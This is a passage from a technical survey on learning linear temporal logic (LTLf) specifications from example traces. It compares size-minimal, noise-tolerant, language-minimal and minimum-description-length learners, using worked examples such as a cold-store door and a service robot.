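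| Formula | Size if G is basic | Distinct subformulas with only ¬, ∨, X, U | Nodes with only ¬, ∨, X, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| XXp | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gp, shortest form above | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Gp, by the definitions | 2 | 5 | 8 |

In the smaller notation, no formula of size 1 or 2 fits the two traces, and XXp is the only formula of size 3 that does, up to equivalence. The learner therefore returns XXp, which allows the door to be open at the first two steps and at every step after the third. The data are the same in both cases, and both notations can express the same languages.

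The difference-listing method also gives XXp for this sample, since the two traces first differ at step three. So when traces are short and the notation is sparse, the rule can return the kind of formula it was meant to avoid. Longer traces help. If the positive trace has five closed steps and the negative one differs only at the last, the method gives XXXXp, which has five subformulas, while Gp still has four. More negative examples also help. If ∅ p p and p ∅ p are negative too, XXp no longer fits, and spelling out the three steps as p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp takes five subformulas even if ∧ is basic, one more than Gp.

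Adding an operator can also lead the learner to choose a formula other than the intended one. For the two traces of the waste-collecting robot, allowing U makes h U o the smallest formula that fits, with three nodes. This formula requires the robot to stay in the hallway until it reaches the office, but leaves out the container.

Limits on negation have a similar effect. Roy and Huang allow ¬ only in front of propositions, which simplifies their search. A learner then can't write ¬(p U q), which has four nodes. If the other operators are ∧, ∨, X, F, G and U, one equivalent is G¬q ∨ (¬q U (¬p ∧ ¬q)), which has eight nodes even if each negated proposition counts as one.

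These differences make formula sizes hard to compare between tools. The GPU algorithm uses fewer operators than Bolt, and Bathie and colleagues conclude that comparing the sizes of the two tools' formulas makes little sense. Within a single tool, the list of basic operators reflects assumptions about which requirements are likely. Including G shortens formulas that express "always", which is sensible for a cold store, but it is a decision about the domain that the examples don't support.

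### When some labels are wrong

A single wrong label can force a learner to return a large formula or one that is badly off the mark. Gaglione and colleagues let the learner make some mistakes. They define the loss of a formula as the fraction of the examples that it misclassifies,

l(S, φ) = (number of examples in S that φ misclassifies) / (number of examples in S),

and look for a smallest formula whose loss is at most a threshold κ chosen by the user.

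Their method changes the SAT problem into a MaxSAT problem, which has both hard and soft constraints. The hard constraints, on the form of the formula and the meaning of its operators, must all hold. The labels become weighted soft constraints, and the solver maximizes the total satisfied weight. The learner again increases n until the satisfied weight reaches 1 − κ. At that size it returns a formula with the lowest loss, which eliminates some ties.

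Ten recordings from the cold store show how much depends on κ. Suppose the owner wants Gp but labels one recording, p p ∅ p, as correct by mistake:

- positive: p p, p p p, p p p p, p p p p p, p p ∅ p
- negative: ∅ ∅ ∅, ∅ ∅ p, ∅ p p, p ∅ p, p p ∅

With κ = 0.1, the learner returns Gp, which misclassifies only the mislabelled trace. With κ = 0, it has to accept that trace and needs a formula with more than two subformulas. One that fits is p ∧ Xp ∧ FGp, which requires the door to be closed at the first two steps and the last. With κ = 0.2, the learner stops at size 1 and returns p, which misclassifies p ∅ p and p p ∅, the only two recordings that show that a door that starts closed must stay closed.

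A threshold treats every misclassified example as equally likely to be noise. If the most informative negative examples are rare, as they often are when mistakes are dangerous or expensive, a high threshold lets the learner ignore them. Gaglione and colleagues' method accepts different weights for different examples, but someone has to know which examples deserve more weight.

The MaxSAT method is slow for large formulas, for the same reasons as the SAT method. Gaglione and colleagues therefore also use it to learn small formulas for the nodes of a decision tree, but this doesn't guarantee the smallest possible tree. Scarlet needs only a small change to accept formulas that misclassify some examples. In Raha and colleagues' tests with error thresholds of 1%, 5% and 10%, it was faster than the MaxSAT learner.

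### When the recordings themselves are uncertain

When a sensor is faulty, the label is right but the recorded trace is wrong. Fahim and colleagues model this error with the Hamming distance, the number of places at which two traces of equal length disagree about whether a proposition holds. They assume that the true trace is within a distance k of the observed one, and group all the traces within that distance. If the door sensor may have been wrong once, the group for p p p contains four traces: p p p, ∅ p p, p ∅ p and p p ∅.

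The learner then looks for a smallest formula that classifies at least one trace from each group correctly, again with a threshold κ for groups that it may get wrong. An extra variable for each trace in a group records whether the learner selects it. A selected trace must agree with the formula, and the solver minimises the share of groups with no selected trace. The user can also list propositions that the formula must mention. The groups grow quickly with k. For five steps and three propositions, a group contains 16 traces if k = 1 and 1,941 if k = 4.

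This gives the learner more freedom, and a learner that minimises size uses it to find smaller formulas. Take the positive trace p p p and the negative trace p p ∅ again, now with k = 1. The group for the negative trace includes ∅ p ∅. If the learner selects that trace and keeps p p p as it is, the formula p fits. The learner then returns p, which constrains only the first step, instead of the Gp it returned with exact recordings.

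Fahim and colleagues' results show a similar loss. They generated traces from known formulas, altered them, and ran their learner in ten settings. For a heating and cooling system, the true formula was G((hot ∧ Occ) → X AC), meaning that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. In three of the four settings the learner returned G(AC → Occ), which reverses the direction of the requirement and leaves out the temperature. The remaining six settings used common patterns:

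| True formula | Learned formula |
|---|---|
| G(x₁ → Gx₀) | G(x₁ → x₀) |
| Fx₁ → (¬x₀ U x₁) | ¬x₀ U x₁ |
| G¬x₀ | ¬x₀ |
| G¬x₀ ∨ F(x₀ ∧ Fx₁) | (x₁ → x₀) U x₀ |
| Fx₀ | x₀ |
| Fx₁ → (x₀ U x₁) | x₀ U x₁ |

None of the ten learned formulas is equivalent to the true one. Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary, but they consider their formulas closer to the truth than those of the MaxSAT learner, which often returned a bare proposition such as x₁. Several rows fit that description, but they judged closeness by reading the formulas and leave a formal measure of distance to future work.

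Part of the improvement also comes from the list of required propositions. When Fahim and colleagues gave the MaxSAT learner the same list, it returned exactly the same formula as their method in four of the ten settings. In one of these it took 1 second instead of 30.

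## What a preference for small formulas guarantees

Choosing the smallest formula that fits is a form of Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. People defend it by claiming that short formulas are easier to read, that they predict the labels of new traces better, and that they are more likely to be what the demonstrator had in mind. One of these claims can hold when another fails. For example, the formula p is easy to read and may predict most labels correctly, even if the owner of the cold store wants Gp.

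The claim that smaller formulas are easier to read has the least evidence behind it. Neider and Gavran state it as a belief, and it is plausible when one formula is ten times as long as another, but size is a poor guide to readability among formulas with only a few nodes. For example, people often misread p U q, which has three nodes, while G(o → Fc) has five and reads almost like its English translation.

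### How many traces make a consistent formula reliable

Blumer and colleagues (1987) showed in *Occam's Razor* that a fast method for finding a nearly smallest consistent hypothesis is also a fast method for "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, meaning that the hypothesis will probably make few errors on new examples. Kearns and Vazirani prove this with a short counting argument in a chapter of their learning theory textbook, also titled *Occam's Razor*.

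Let H be a finite class of formulas that contains the correct one. The traces are independent draws from one distribution D, and the correct formula determines their labels. A formula's error is the probability that it mislabels a new trace from D. Let ε be an error limit and δ a failure probability.

1. A formula whose error exceeds ε classifies one random trace correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. It classifies m independent traces correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
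2. H contains at most |H| such formulas, so the probability that any of them is consistent with the whole sample is at most |H| · e^(−εm).
3. This is at most δ if m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many traces, the learner can return any consistent formula in H. With probability at least 1 − δ, that formula's error is at most ε.

For a class as large as the 5.1 million formulas that Roy and Huang's learner generated, with ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is (15.44 + 3.00)/0.05, or 369 traces. The class of thirteen formulas needs 112. The 31.4 million formulas from their run with a larger size bound need 406, only 37 more than the class about a sixth as large. The error limit ε matters more, since halving it doubles the number of traces.

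An engineer can use the bound without knowing the size of the correct formula. A learner that returns a smallest consistent formula never returns one larger than the correct formula, because the correct formula is also consistent. Its answer therefore lies in the class of formulas up to the correct formula's size. With three propositions, each additional node multiplies the number of formulas by about ten, which adds about 46 traces at ε = 0.05.

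The formula doesn't have to be the smallest one, and no fast method for finding the smallest is known. Kearns and Vazirani let the hypothesis grow with the number of examples m, as long as its length in bits grows no faster than m^β for some β below 1. The formula that lists all the differences between positive and negative examples grows too fast to meet this condition. It is like a table that stores every example with its label, which would not be expected to predict the labels of new examples.

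A partial converse also holds. Board and Pitt proved in 1990 that any PAC-learnable class whose hypotheses can carry lists of exceptions is also learnable by finding short consistent hypotheses, as Keinath-Esmail (2023) recounts in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*. The hypothesis length in their proof depends on δ, and Keinath-Esmail removes this dependence. LTLf seems to meet the condition on exceptions, since a formula can describe any finite set of them letter by letter.

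### What a low error leaves open

A formula with a low error can still be the wrong specification. Suppose the owner wants Gp, and in one run out of a thousand the door starts closed and opens later. A sample of 369 runs has a 69% chance (0.999^369) of containing no such run. In that case the formula p fits every recording, and a learner that minimises size returns it. Its error is 0.1%, far below the 5% limit, so the guarantee holds. But a controller built from p may open the door at the second step of every run.

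The bound covers runs like those in the sample, but using the learned formula to control the robot changes the distribution of runs. The bound also assumes that traces are drawn independently from D, which is easy to violate. Three-step pieces cut from one long recording aren't independent, because a door that is closed in one piece is probably still closed in the next. Traces that a teacher selects for being informative don't follow D, although they may be more useful than random ones.

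The bound guarantees almost nothing when the learner has only demonstrations. If D produces only correct runs, the formula `true` labels every run correctly, so its error is zero.

### A small class, not a simple formula

The counting argument uses the number of formulas in H but not their length. Shalizi (2010) makes this objection in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, where he numbers all possible classification rules and keeps only those whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m up to n, the number of examples. Most of these rules are enormous programs, but there are only about n/ln n of them. If one of them classifies all the examples correctly, the same argument guarantees that it will probably predict well. The bound applies to short rules because there are few of them, and it applies just as well to any equally small set chosen without looking at the labels.

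For temporal logic, this means that 369 traces are also enough for 5.1 million formulas of 200 nodes each, if the formulas are selected in advance. But such a selection will probably contain no formula that fits the traces. A class of short formulas is more likely to contain one if real requirements tend to be short, but the theorem doesn't support that assumption.

Formula size matters even less if the learner can set some traces aside for testing. Roy and Huang fix the final formula and then test it on P new traces. If it classifies all of them correctly, its error is at most ln(1/δ)/P with confidence 1 − δ. For a formula of any size, 60 traces are enough to bound the error by ε = 0.05 with δ = 0.05. This bound has no ln|H| term because the learner chose the formula before seeing these traces.

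In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2023) defends a qualified version of the razor that accepts the point about classes. He treats simplicity as a property of a class of hypotheses and measures it by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. A class of 5.1 million formulas has a VC dimension of at most 22, because labelling 23 traces in every possible way takes 2²³, or about 8.4 million, different formulas. Full LTLf has an infinite VC dimension, since some formula produces any given labelling of any finite set of traces. A standard theorem that Sterkenburg uses then implies that no fixed number of traces gives the guarantee for every target and distribution.

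Sterkenburg argues that someone who wants a strong guarantee has to express their assumptions as a simple class. But the guarantee is only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best formula in that class, H. That formula may be a poor one, and only prior knowledge can indicate whether H contains anything good. In a second paper with the same main title, he extends the argument to methods that accept a worse fit in return for a simpler hypothesis, as learners for noisy labels do.

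### Learning by enumeration

Gold's 1967 work also guarantees that a learner will find the target formula itself if the examples are labeled. According to his abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, an informant presents every string at least once and indicates whether it belongs to the language. The learner works through a fixed list of hypotheses and at each point answers with the first one consistent with the data so far, which is how the textbook chapter *Beyond Identification by Enumeration* defines the method.

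Suppose the list contains every LTLf formula, and the first one equivalent to the target is formula k. Each of the k − 1 formulas before it disagrees with the target on at least one trace. The informant eventually presents all these traces, and from then on the learner returns formula k. No later example can rule it out, because it agrees with the target on every trace.

Ordering the formulas by size gives a suitable list, since a finite set of propositions allows only finitely many formulas of each size. If several consistent formulas tie for smallest, the learner can pick any of them and still settle on the target, up to equivalence, because the examples eventually rule out every inequivalent formula no larger than the target.

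However, the argument works for any list that contains every formula and puts only finitely many before each one, even a list that places a thousand long formulas before Gp. Ordering formulas by strictness doesn't work, because infinitely many LTLf formulas are stricter than Gp and would come before it. Ordering by size is therefore convenient, but the argument gives no reason to think it reaches the target sooner than another order would.

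### Characteristic samples

Enumeration also shows what a helpful teacher can do with finitely many traces. A sample S is characteristic for a formula φ and a particular learner if φ is consistent with S and the learner returns φ or an equivalent formula from S, no matter how many more examples consistent with φ are added to it.

If a learner's list begins p, ¬p, Xp, Fp, Gp, with p as the only proposition, then the two negative traces p ∅ and ∅ p form a characteristic sample for Gp. The trace p ∅ rules out p, and ∅ p rules out ¬p, Xp and Fp, so the learner returns Gp without seeing any positive examples.

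Ten Cate and colleagues use the same construction to prove that all of LTL has characteristic samples over finite words. The teacher and the learner agree on an order of all formulas. For each formula that comes before the target and isn't equivalent to it, the teacher adds one trace that satisfies only one of the two formulas.

This is compatible with the result that no formula of full LTLf has a unique characterisation. A uniquely characterising sample has to work for every learner that returns a consistent formula, so it must rule out infinitely many rivals, whereas a characteristic sample has to work for only one learner, and only finitely many formulas come before the target on that learner's list. In the example, p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp and Gp ∨ XXXp are consistent with both negative traces, but the learner never reaches them. If another learner's list had p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp before Gp, the teacher would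 have to add a trace, such as the one-letter trace p labelled positive.

Ten Cate and colleagues point out that if two formulas aren't equivalent, at least one of their characteristic samples for the same learner must contain a trace on which they disagree. Otherwise both formulas would fit the two samples combined, and the learner would have to return two different formulas for the same data. When the learner's list runs from small to large, the sample for the larger formula has to contain such a trace. An owner who wants Gp can leave out p p p ∅, but one who wants only the first three steps closed has to supply that trace or another that rules out Gp. A preference for small formulas thus shifts the work of supplying these traces from people with short requirements to people with longer ones.

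Gold's method needs a number of examples exponential in the size of the formula. Ten Cate and colleagues cite a 1972 result by Barzdin and Freivalds that a polynomial number can be enough, but neither figure accounts for the examples' length. They derive an upper bound on the total length, doubly exponential in the size of the formula, by translating the formula into a deterministic automaton and using a characteristic sample for the automaton. Some formulas of size proportional to n need an automaton with at least 2^(2^n) states, which is more than four billion for n = 5. A method that avoids automata might do better, but nobody has found one.

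### How long real requirements are

The best-known evidence that people want short formulas is a survey in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999). The survey collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including hardware, communication protocols, avionics and databases, and compared the specifications with a catalogue of eight patterns. Each pattern can apply to the whole run or to part of it, such as the steps between two events. Of the 555 specifications, 511 (92%) matched a pattern, and three patterns covered about 80%.

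| Pattern | Formula for the whole run | Nodes | Specifications | Applying to the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | G(p → Fq) | 5 | 245 | 241 |
| Universality | Gp | 2 | 119 | 110 |
| Absence | G¬p | 3 | 85 | 41 |

About 71% of the specifications therefore had one of the three short forms in the table. The formulas themselves can be longer, because p and q may stand for combinations of propositions. Some of the specifications were also written in languages other than LTL.

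The survey is better evidence that specifications take a few recurring shapes than that they are short. A learner that ranks formulas by size places XXp, which has three nodes, above the most common pattern in the survey, although none of the eight patterns requires something to hold at a fixed step.

The survey also records what people managed to write, which may be simpler than what they wanted. Dwyer and colleagues, with their collaborators and students, wrote 304 of the 555 specifications. Of the 165 this group wrote before the catalogue existed, 5% applied to only part of a run, compared with 33% of the 139 it wrote afterwards, when some of the more complex patterns also appeared for the first time. The samples are small and the group was testing its own idea, but the change suggests that some of the earlier specifications were simple because complex ones, for which people most need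 a learner, were hard to write.

Tests of learners can't show how long real requirements are, because researchers usually choose short target formulas. For example, Roy and Huang's 36 targets have two to seven nodes and follow common patterns.

A longer requirement often has a shorter alternative that fits most of the same runs. In the survey, 41 specifications were response patterns with the extra condition that some event must not occur between the trigger and the response. The service robot's rule against a second pickup has this form. If a negated proposition counts as one node, G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)) has seven nodes. The alternative G(pickup → FX deliver), which allows the second pickup, has six. In a simulated run, Roy and Huang's learner kept the shorter formula until the teacher rejected a trace with two pickups and one delivery. A warehouse where robots rarely make this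 mistake may have no recording of it.

Dwyer and colleagues open their paper with a harder case, in which an elevator may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors there. Their LTL formula for this rule has 40 nodes. A formula in the same style that allows only one arrival has 25. Every run that breaks the two-arrival rule also breaks the one-arrival rule, so no negative example can favour the longer formula. A learner that minimises size will choose the one-arrival rule over the two-arrival rule until it receives a correct run in which the elevator arrives exactly twice.

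## Balancing size against strictness when every example is positive

Demonstrations usually come without negative examples because somebody would have to produce the bad runs. In their work on positive examples, Roy and colleagues point to medical devices and self-driving cars, where a negative example could mean injuring a patient or hitting a pedestrian. If the system's workings are hidden, an observer can only record its behavior, which isn't enough to establish that other behavior is impossible. Access to the design doesn't always help, because proving that a system can never produce a given trace is itself a verification problem, which can be infeasible for complex designs (Ehlers, Gavran and Neider, 2020, *Learning Properties in LTL ∩ ACTL from Positive Examples Only*).

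Without negative examples, the smallest formula that fits is "true", and the strictest one permits only the demonstrations. A learner therefore has to balance size against strictness, and someone has to choose that balance. One way is to limit the size and maximise strictness within the limit. Another is to measure size and looseness in bits and minimise their sum.

### The strictest formula within a size bound

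Avellaneda and Petrenko proposed the first approach in 2018 for deterministic finite automata (DFAs), simple state machines that accept or reject finite traces. Roy and colleagues extended it to LTLf. The user supplies the demonstrations and a size bound n, and the learner has to return a formula φ such that

- φ is true on every demonstration;
- φ has at most n distinct subformulas;
- no other formula that meets these two conditions is stricter than φ.

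Such a formula is called language-minimal. Their main algorithm, which they call semi-symbolic, reaches one by repeatedly looking for something stricter:

1. Start with the hypothesis φ = true and an empty list of negative examples.
2. Ask a solver for a formula ψ within the bound that is true on every demonstration, false on every trace in the list, and false on at least one trace that φ accepts.
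3. If there is no such ψ, return φ.
4. If ψ implies φ, then ψ is stricter, so make it the new hypothesis and go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise, find a trace that ψ accepts and φ rejects, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

The trace added in step 5 rules out ψ, but it can't rule out any formula stricter than φ, because such a formula also rejects the trace. (Roy and colleagues' description of this step swaps the two formulas, but a trace that ψ already rejects wouldn't rule out ψ.) These invented traces are negative only because the current hypothesis rejects them, not because anyone has judged them to be wrong.

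Take the demonstration p p p and the bound n = 2. Suppose the solver first proposes Fp, then p, then Gp, each stricter than the last. It may next propose Xp, since Gp accepts the one-letter trace p and Xp does not. But Xp doesn't imply Gp, so the learner adds ∅ p to its list, which rules out Xp. No candidates remain, so the learner returns Gp. If the solver had proposed Xp right after Fp, the learner would have adopted Xp, later rejected Gp because of the one-letter trace p, and returned Xp.

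Roy and colleagues compare this with a counterexample-guided algorithm, which doesn't require ψ to reject any trace that φ accepts. The solver can then propose formulas weaker than or equivalent to the hypothesis, and the learner has to eliminate them one at a time. To remove a weaker formula, the learner adds a trace to the list, and it keeps a second list of equivalent formulas. When it finds a stricter formula, it also adds a trace that only the old hypothesis accepts.

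The stronger condition in the semi-symbolic algorithm requires a lot of computation, because the solver has to find a trace on which φ and ψ differ, and that trace can be very long. To guarantee a language-minimal result, Roy and colleagues allow for traces of up to 2^(2^(n+1)) letters, a number with 617 digits when n = 10. In their experiments they cut the limit to 8 and acknowledge that the algorithm then no longer solves the problem as stated. With this limit and n = 10, for instance, the solver can't detect that p is stricter than p ∨ X⁸p, because the two formulas agree on every trace of up to eight letters.

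### What the algorithms recovered

In one test, Roy and colleagues took 12 formulas based on common specification patterns and generated 10,000 positive traces of ten letters from each. With n = 10 and a limit of 1,000 seconds, the semi-symbolic algorithm ran 174% faster on average than the counterexample-guided one. Its formula was equivalent to the true one or stricter in five of the 12 cases, compared with three for the other algorithm. In the remaining cases, the learned formula permitted some trace that the true formula forbids. This could be because of the time limit or the eight-letter limit, or because the learned formula was language-minimal but incomparable with the true one.

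Any formulas that were too strict still count among the five successes, and the test made such formulas likely because every trace had ten letters. If the true formula is Gp, then Gp ∧ Xp also fits all the traces. It has only four distinct subformulas and is stricter because it excludes a run of one step. So a learner that found a language-minimal formula for n = 10 could never return Gp, even if it saw every possible ten-letter demonstration. Demonstrations of different lengths, including very short ones, would rule out Gp ∧ Xp.

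The other test used 10,000 traces of a simulated drone, which a clustering method had sorted into three groups. With a one-hour limit, the semi-symbolic algorithm was 261% faster. One formula it found, Fx₁ → Gx₁, means that the drone either glides all the time or never does. Another, G(x₂ → x₃), means that a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll. These are readable summaries of what the drone did, and for that purpose it matters little whether another drone would be allowed to behave differently. Roy and colleagues also tried an algorithm that needs no invented negative examples, but it was several orders of magnitude slower and timed out on the drone data even for n = 1.

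### How the bound changes the answer

The size bound determines how far the learner generalises. The table lists every language-minimal formula, up to equivalence, for the single demonstration p p p.

| Bound on distinct subformulas | Language-minimal formulas |
|---|---|
| 1 | p |
| 2 | Gp, Xp |
| 3 | Gp, XGp, XXp, p ∧ Xp |
| 7 or more | Gp ∧ XX¬Xp |

The last formula requires the door to be closed at every step and the third step to be the final one, so p p p is the only trace that satisfies it. Every formula that fits the demonstration accepts p p p, so this one is at least as strict as any of them. Once the bound reaches 7, the learner must choose it and overfits completely. The cold store's owner gets a sensible formula only if the bound is 2 or a little more, and can't tell from a single recording which bound to use.

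More demonstrations make a generous size bound safer. If the door is closed throughout every demonstration and the longest one has N letters, then Gp ∧ ¬Xᴺp fits them all. This formula has N + 4 distinct subformulas, so it exceeds a bound of n = 10 once a demonstration has seven letters. Long demonstrations rule out upper limits on run length in this way, and short ones rule out lower limits.

For bounds of 2 and 3, several incomparable formulas are language-minimal. Roy and colleagues ask for only one of them and leave finding all of them to future work. The search order in their implementation helps choose among them by adding a second preference for small formulas. The implementation starts with formulas of size 1 and raises the size step by step, keeping its hypothesis. From p p p it would find p at size 1. At size 2 it would look only for something stricter than p, which Gp is and Xp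 isn't. It would therefore return Gp for n = 2 and keep it for n = 3.

### Counting traces instead of comparing languages

Another way to break such ties is to count how many traces each formula accepts. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (Bordais and Neider, 2025) applies this to automata with at most n states, counting the accepted traces of up to 2n − 2 letters. An automaton with the lowest count is language-minimal. If another automaton with at most n states had a strictly smaller language, it would reject some trace of at most 2n − 2 letters that the first accepts, and so would have a lower count.

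Their theorem doesn't carry over directly to formulas, because an LTLf formula can be much smaller than its automaton. But the idea is easy to apply to the four candidates for n = 3. Among traces of one to four letters, Gp accepts 4, XGp accepts 6, p ∧ Xp accepts 7 and XXp accepts 12. Choosing the formula that accepts the fewest traces therefore selects Gp, and this time the solver's search order doesn't matter.

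Counting also reduces the number of solver calls in theory. A learner that moves from each language to a smaller one may need exponentially many steps, since no one has proved a better bound. With counts, it can use binary search, which takes at most (2n − 1) · log₂ m calls for n states and m letters, or 19 calls for ten states and two letters. Bordais and Neider prove that deciding whether some automaton within the size bound has at most a given count is NP-complete, so there is unlikely to be an efficient method for finding the lowest count. Finding some language-minimal automaton might still be easier. In their experiments, the counting algorithm was slower than the earlier one by Roy and colleagues, but a quick approximate version showed promise for choosing the earlier algorithm's starting point.

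### A class in which the strictest formula is unique

Ehlers and colleagues avoid ties by changing what the bound measures. They work with infinite words and learn only properties that can be expressed in both LTL and ACTL, a branching-time logic in which every temporal operator applies to all paths. Each such property corresponds to a universal very-weak automaton, whose only loops run from a state directly back to itself.

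Such an automaton breaks down into chains of states, and each chain describes one way for a run to go wrong. For G(r → Fa), "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement", the chain has two states. A path can stay in the first state for any length of time. It moves to the second at a step with a request and no acknowledgement, and it can stay there only while no acknowledgement comes. The automaton rejects a word if some path through a chain stays in the last state forever. An automaton with several chains rejects every word that any one of them rejects, so adding a chain is like adding a requirement with "and".

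An automaton is n-tight for a set of demonstrations if it accepts all of them and has no chain longer than n, and if no other automaton with these properties has a strictly smaller language. All n-tight automata for the same demonstrations have the same language. The learner constructs one by combining every chain of up to n states that rejects no demonstration. No automaton within the bound can be stricter, because every chain it could use either rejects a demonstration or is already included. The construction works because the bound limits the length of each chain but not the number of chains. If the bound applied to the whole formula, two requirements could each be within it while their conjunction exceeded it, and the learner would have to choose between them.

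Suppose the demonstration is the lasso that repeats p forever. With n = 1, the tight property is Fp. With n = 2, it is Gp, because the learner can add a chain that leaves its first state when the door is open. But if the demonstration also tracks q, and the robot never docks in it, the 2-tight property also includes G¬q. Maximising strictness prohibits everything the demonstrations happen to leave out, as far as the bound allows.

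The number of possible chains grows quickly with n and the number of propositions. With two propositions, there are up to 4,096 chains for n = 2 and about a million for n = 3. With four propositions, there are up to 281 trillion for n = 2. Ehlers and colleagues therefore list only the strongest chains. If a chain allows more letters at each step, it rejects at least as many words, so the learner can skip any chain whose letters are all contained in those of another suitable chain. If an engineer stops the search early, the chains found so far still fit the demonstrations, but the property they define may be too weak.

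The shared class includes GFp but excludes some other properties, such as FGp, "the door stays closed from some step on". To detect a violation of FGp, an automaton would have to detect the door opening again and again, which takes a loop through more than one state. Ehlers and colleagues report that the class still covers the vast majority of specifications in published case studies. The method also needs lassos, which they suggest finding by looking for repeated system states in a simulation, or for repeating patterns if the state is hidden. In a recording as short as p p p, however, any such pattern is a guess.

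They tested the method on ten properties from the specification of a bus that connects components on a chip, generating 50,000 lassos for each. With the right chain length, the learner recovered all ten properties exactly. Nine need chains of two states and took between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds each. The tenth needs chains of three and took 1.2 seconds; with chains of two, the learner returned a weaker property.

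Setting the bound too high mostly just slowed the learner. With n = 3, seven of the nine simpler properties took about a second or less, one took two minutes, and one exceeded the ten-minute limit. Having too few examples was a bigger problem. With only a few hundred, the learner often ran out of time, because the tightest automaton then has many chains, each excluding something that the sample happened to lack. Ehlers and colleagues conclude that the method needs several thousand examples, and they suggest raising n until the result stops changing. That seems reasonable for a large sample, but with a small one each increase may just add more accidental prohibitions.

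### Adding up the bits

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, replaces the bound with an exchange rate. It treats a formula as part of a message that describes the data. The sender first transmits the formula and then whatever the receiver still needs to reconstruct the demonstrations. A strict formula costs more to send but leaves fewer possibilities, so the rest of the message is shorter. The learner chooses the formula φ that minimises

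L(φ) + L(D | φ),

where L(φ) is the number of bits for the formula and L(D | φ) the number of bits for the demonstrations D once the receiver knows φ.

For the cold store, suppose that every demonstration has three steps and p is the only proposition. Formulas use the eight symbols true, p, ¬, ∧, ∨, X, F and G, so each symbol takes 3 bits. If each operator is written before its operands, formulas need no brackets and take 3 bits per node of their syntax tree. If φ accepts m of the eight possible traces, identifying one of those m takes log₂ m bits, so k demonstrations take k · log₂ m bits.

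| Formula | Bits for the formula | Traces accepted | Bits per trace | Total after one p p p | Total after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 3 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| p | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Fp | 6 | 7 | 2.81 | 8.81 | 11.61 |
| Gp | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp | 24 | 1 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

After one demonstration the learner returns p, at 5 bits, and after two it returns Gp, at 6. The second demonstration is identical to the first, so it rules out no further formulas and wouldn't affect a learner that looks for the strictest formula within a bound. It matters here because, if the robot only had to start with the door closed, it would be a coincidence for the door to stay closed both times. This reasoning assumes that the two runs are independent and that all accepted traces are equally likely. If someone had copied the first recording, the learner would draw the same conclusion from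 no new evidence. Code lengths correspond to probabilities, with L(x) = −log₂ P(x), so the principle is closely related to Bayesian inference.

Lengthening a recording can have the same effect as repeating it. With five steps, p accepts 16 traces and takes 3 + 4 = 7 bits after a single closed run, while Gp still takes 6.

The total for p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp stays at 24 bits however many three-step demonstrations there are, because it accepts the same single trace as Gp. Three-step demonstrations therefore can't bring its total below Gp's, even if it is the formula the owner wants, but longer ones can. Suppose the runs have five steps and the door is sometimes open at the fourth or fifth, which rules out Gp. Each run then adds 2 bits to the total for p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp and 4 bits to the total for p. The longer formula's total drops below p's at the eleventh demonstration, with 46 bits against 47.

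The method needs no size bound, but the number of bits used to encode each symbol, b, has a similar role. With three steps per run, Gp gives a shorter total encoding than p once there are more than b/2 closed demonstrations. If a notation with more operators and propositions raises b from 3 to 5, the learner needs three runs instead of two to choose Gp. Unlike a fixed bound, this method shifts the balance toward stricter formulas as data accumulate. Setting b too high delays the change from p to Gp, whereas a size bound of 1 prevents it however many demonstrations arrive.

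### Göbl's rankings

Göbl applied this principle to LTL in a 2023 bachelor's thesis. The program samples 5,000 random formulas, adds all their subformulas, discards those that are false on any demonstration, and ranks the rest by a simplicity score multiplied by a specificity score. In the version that did best on infinite words, the score of a formula with s nodes is

(1 − s / s_max) · (1 − D),

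where s_max is the size of the largest candidate and D is the share of lassos with five stored letters that satisfy the formula.

On the ten bus properties from Ehlers and colleagues, the method ranked the correct formula or an equivalent one among its top five for six properties with 50 demonstrations, seven with 100, and all ten with 1,000. On nine of the patterns from Roy and colleagues, it did so for six with 50 demonstrations and eight with 1,000. Göbl concludes that the method needs far less data than the earlier ones, which their inventors tested with 50,000 and 10,000 examples.

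That comparison is too generous. Ranking the right formula in the top five is easier than returning it outright, and Göbl's lassos were typically longer, so each carried more information. The small pool of candidates may also have helped, because a sample of 5,000 leaves out most of the formulas that could have outranked the correct one. Göbl names the restricted search space as the main limitation.

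The score also departs from the principle by counting specificity once per formula, not once per demonstration. More demonstrations can therefore eliminate candidates but can't change the order of those that remain. In the cold-store example, counting the bits for the trace only once would leave p at 5 and Gp at 6 however many closed runs the learner was given.

This probably explains the one pattern that Göbl's program missed even with 1,000 demonstrations. The program ranked Ga and its equivalents above the correct formula, G(a ∧ (¬b → (¬b U (¬b ∧ c)))). Only one in 32 five-letter lassos satisfies Ga, so its specificity score is already 0.97. A stricter formula can score at most 1, which is too small a gain to offset the correct formula's 11 extra nodes. Under the original principle, a formula that halves the number of permitted traces saves one bit per demonstration, and with 1,000 demonstrations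 that saving would easily outweigh the extra nodes.

Göbl also tried the limit of D as the lassos get longer. This limit is 0 for Gp and FGp and 1 for Fp and GFp, so every formula like GFp has zero specificity, the same as "true". For finite traces, Göbl counted the traces that have at least one correct continuation. That version ranked five of the six safety properties of the bus first with only 50 demonstrations, and the sixth caused a numerical overflow. It found none of the liveness properties, because every finite trace has a continuation that satisfies them.

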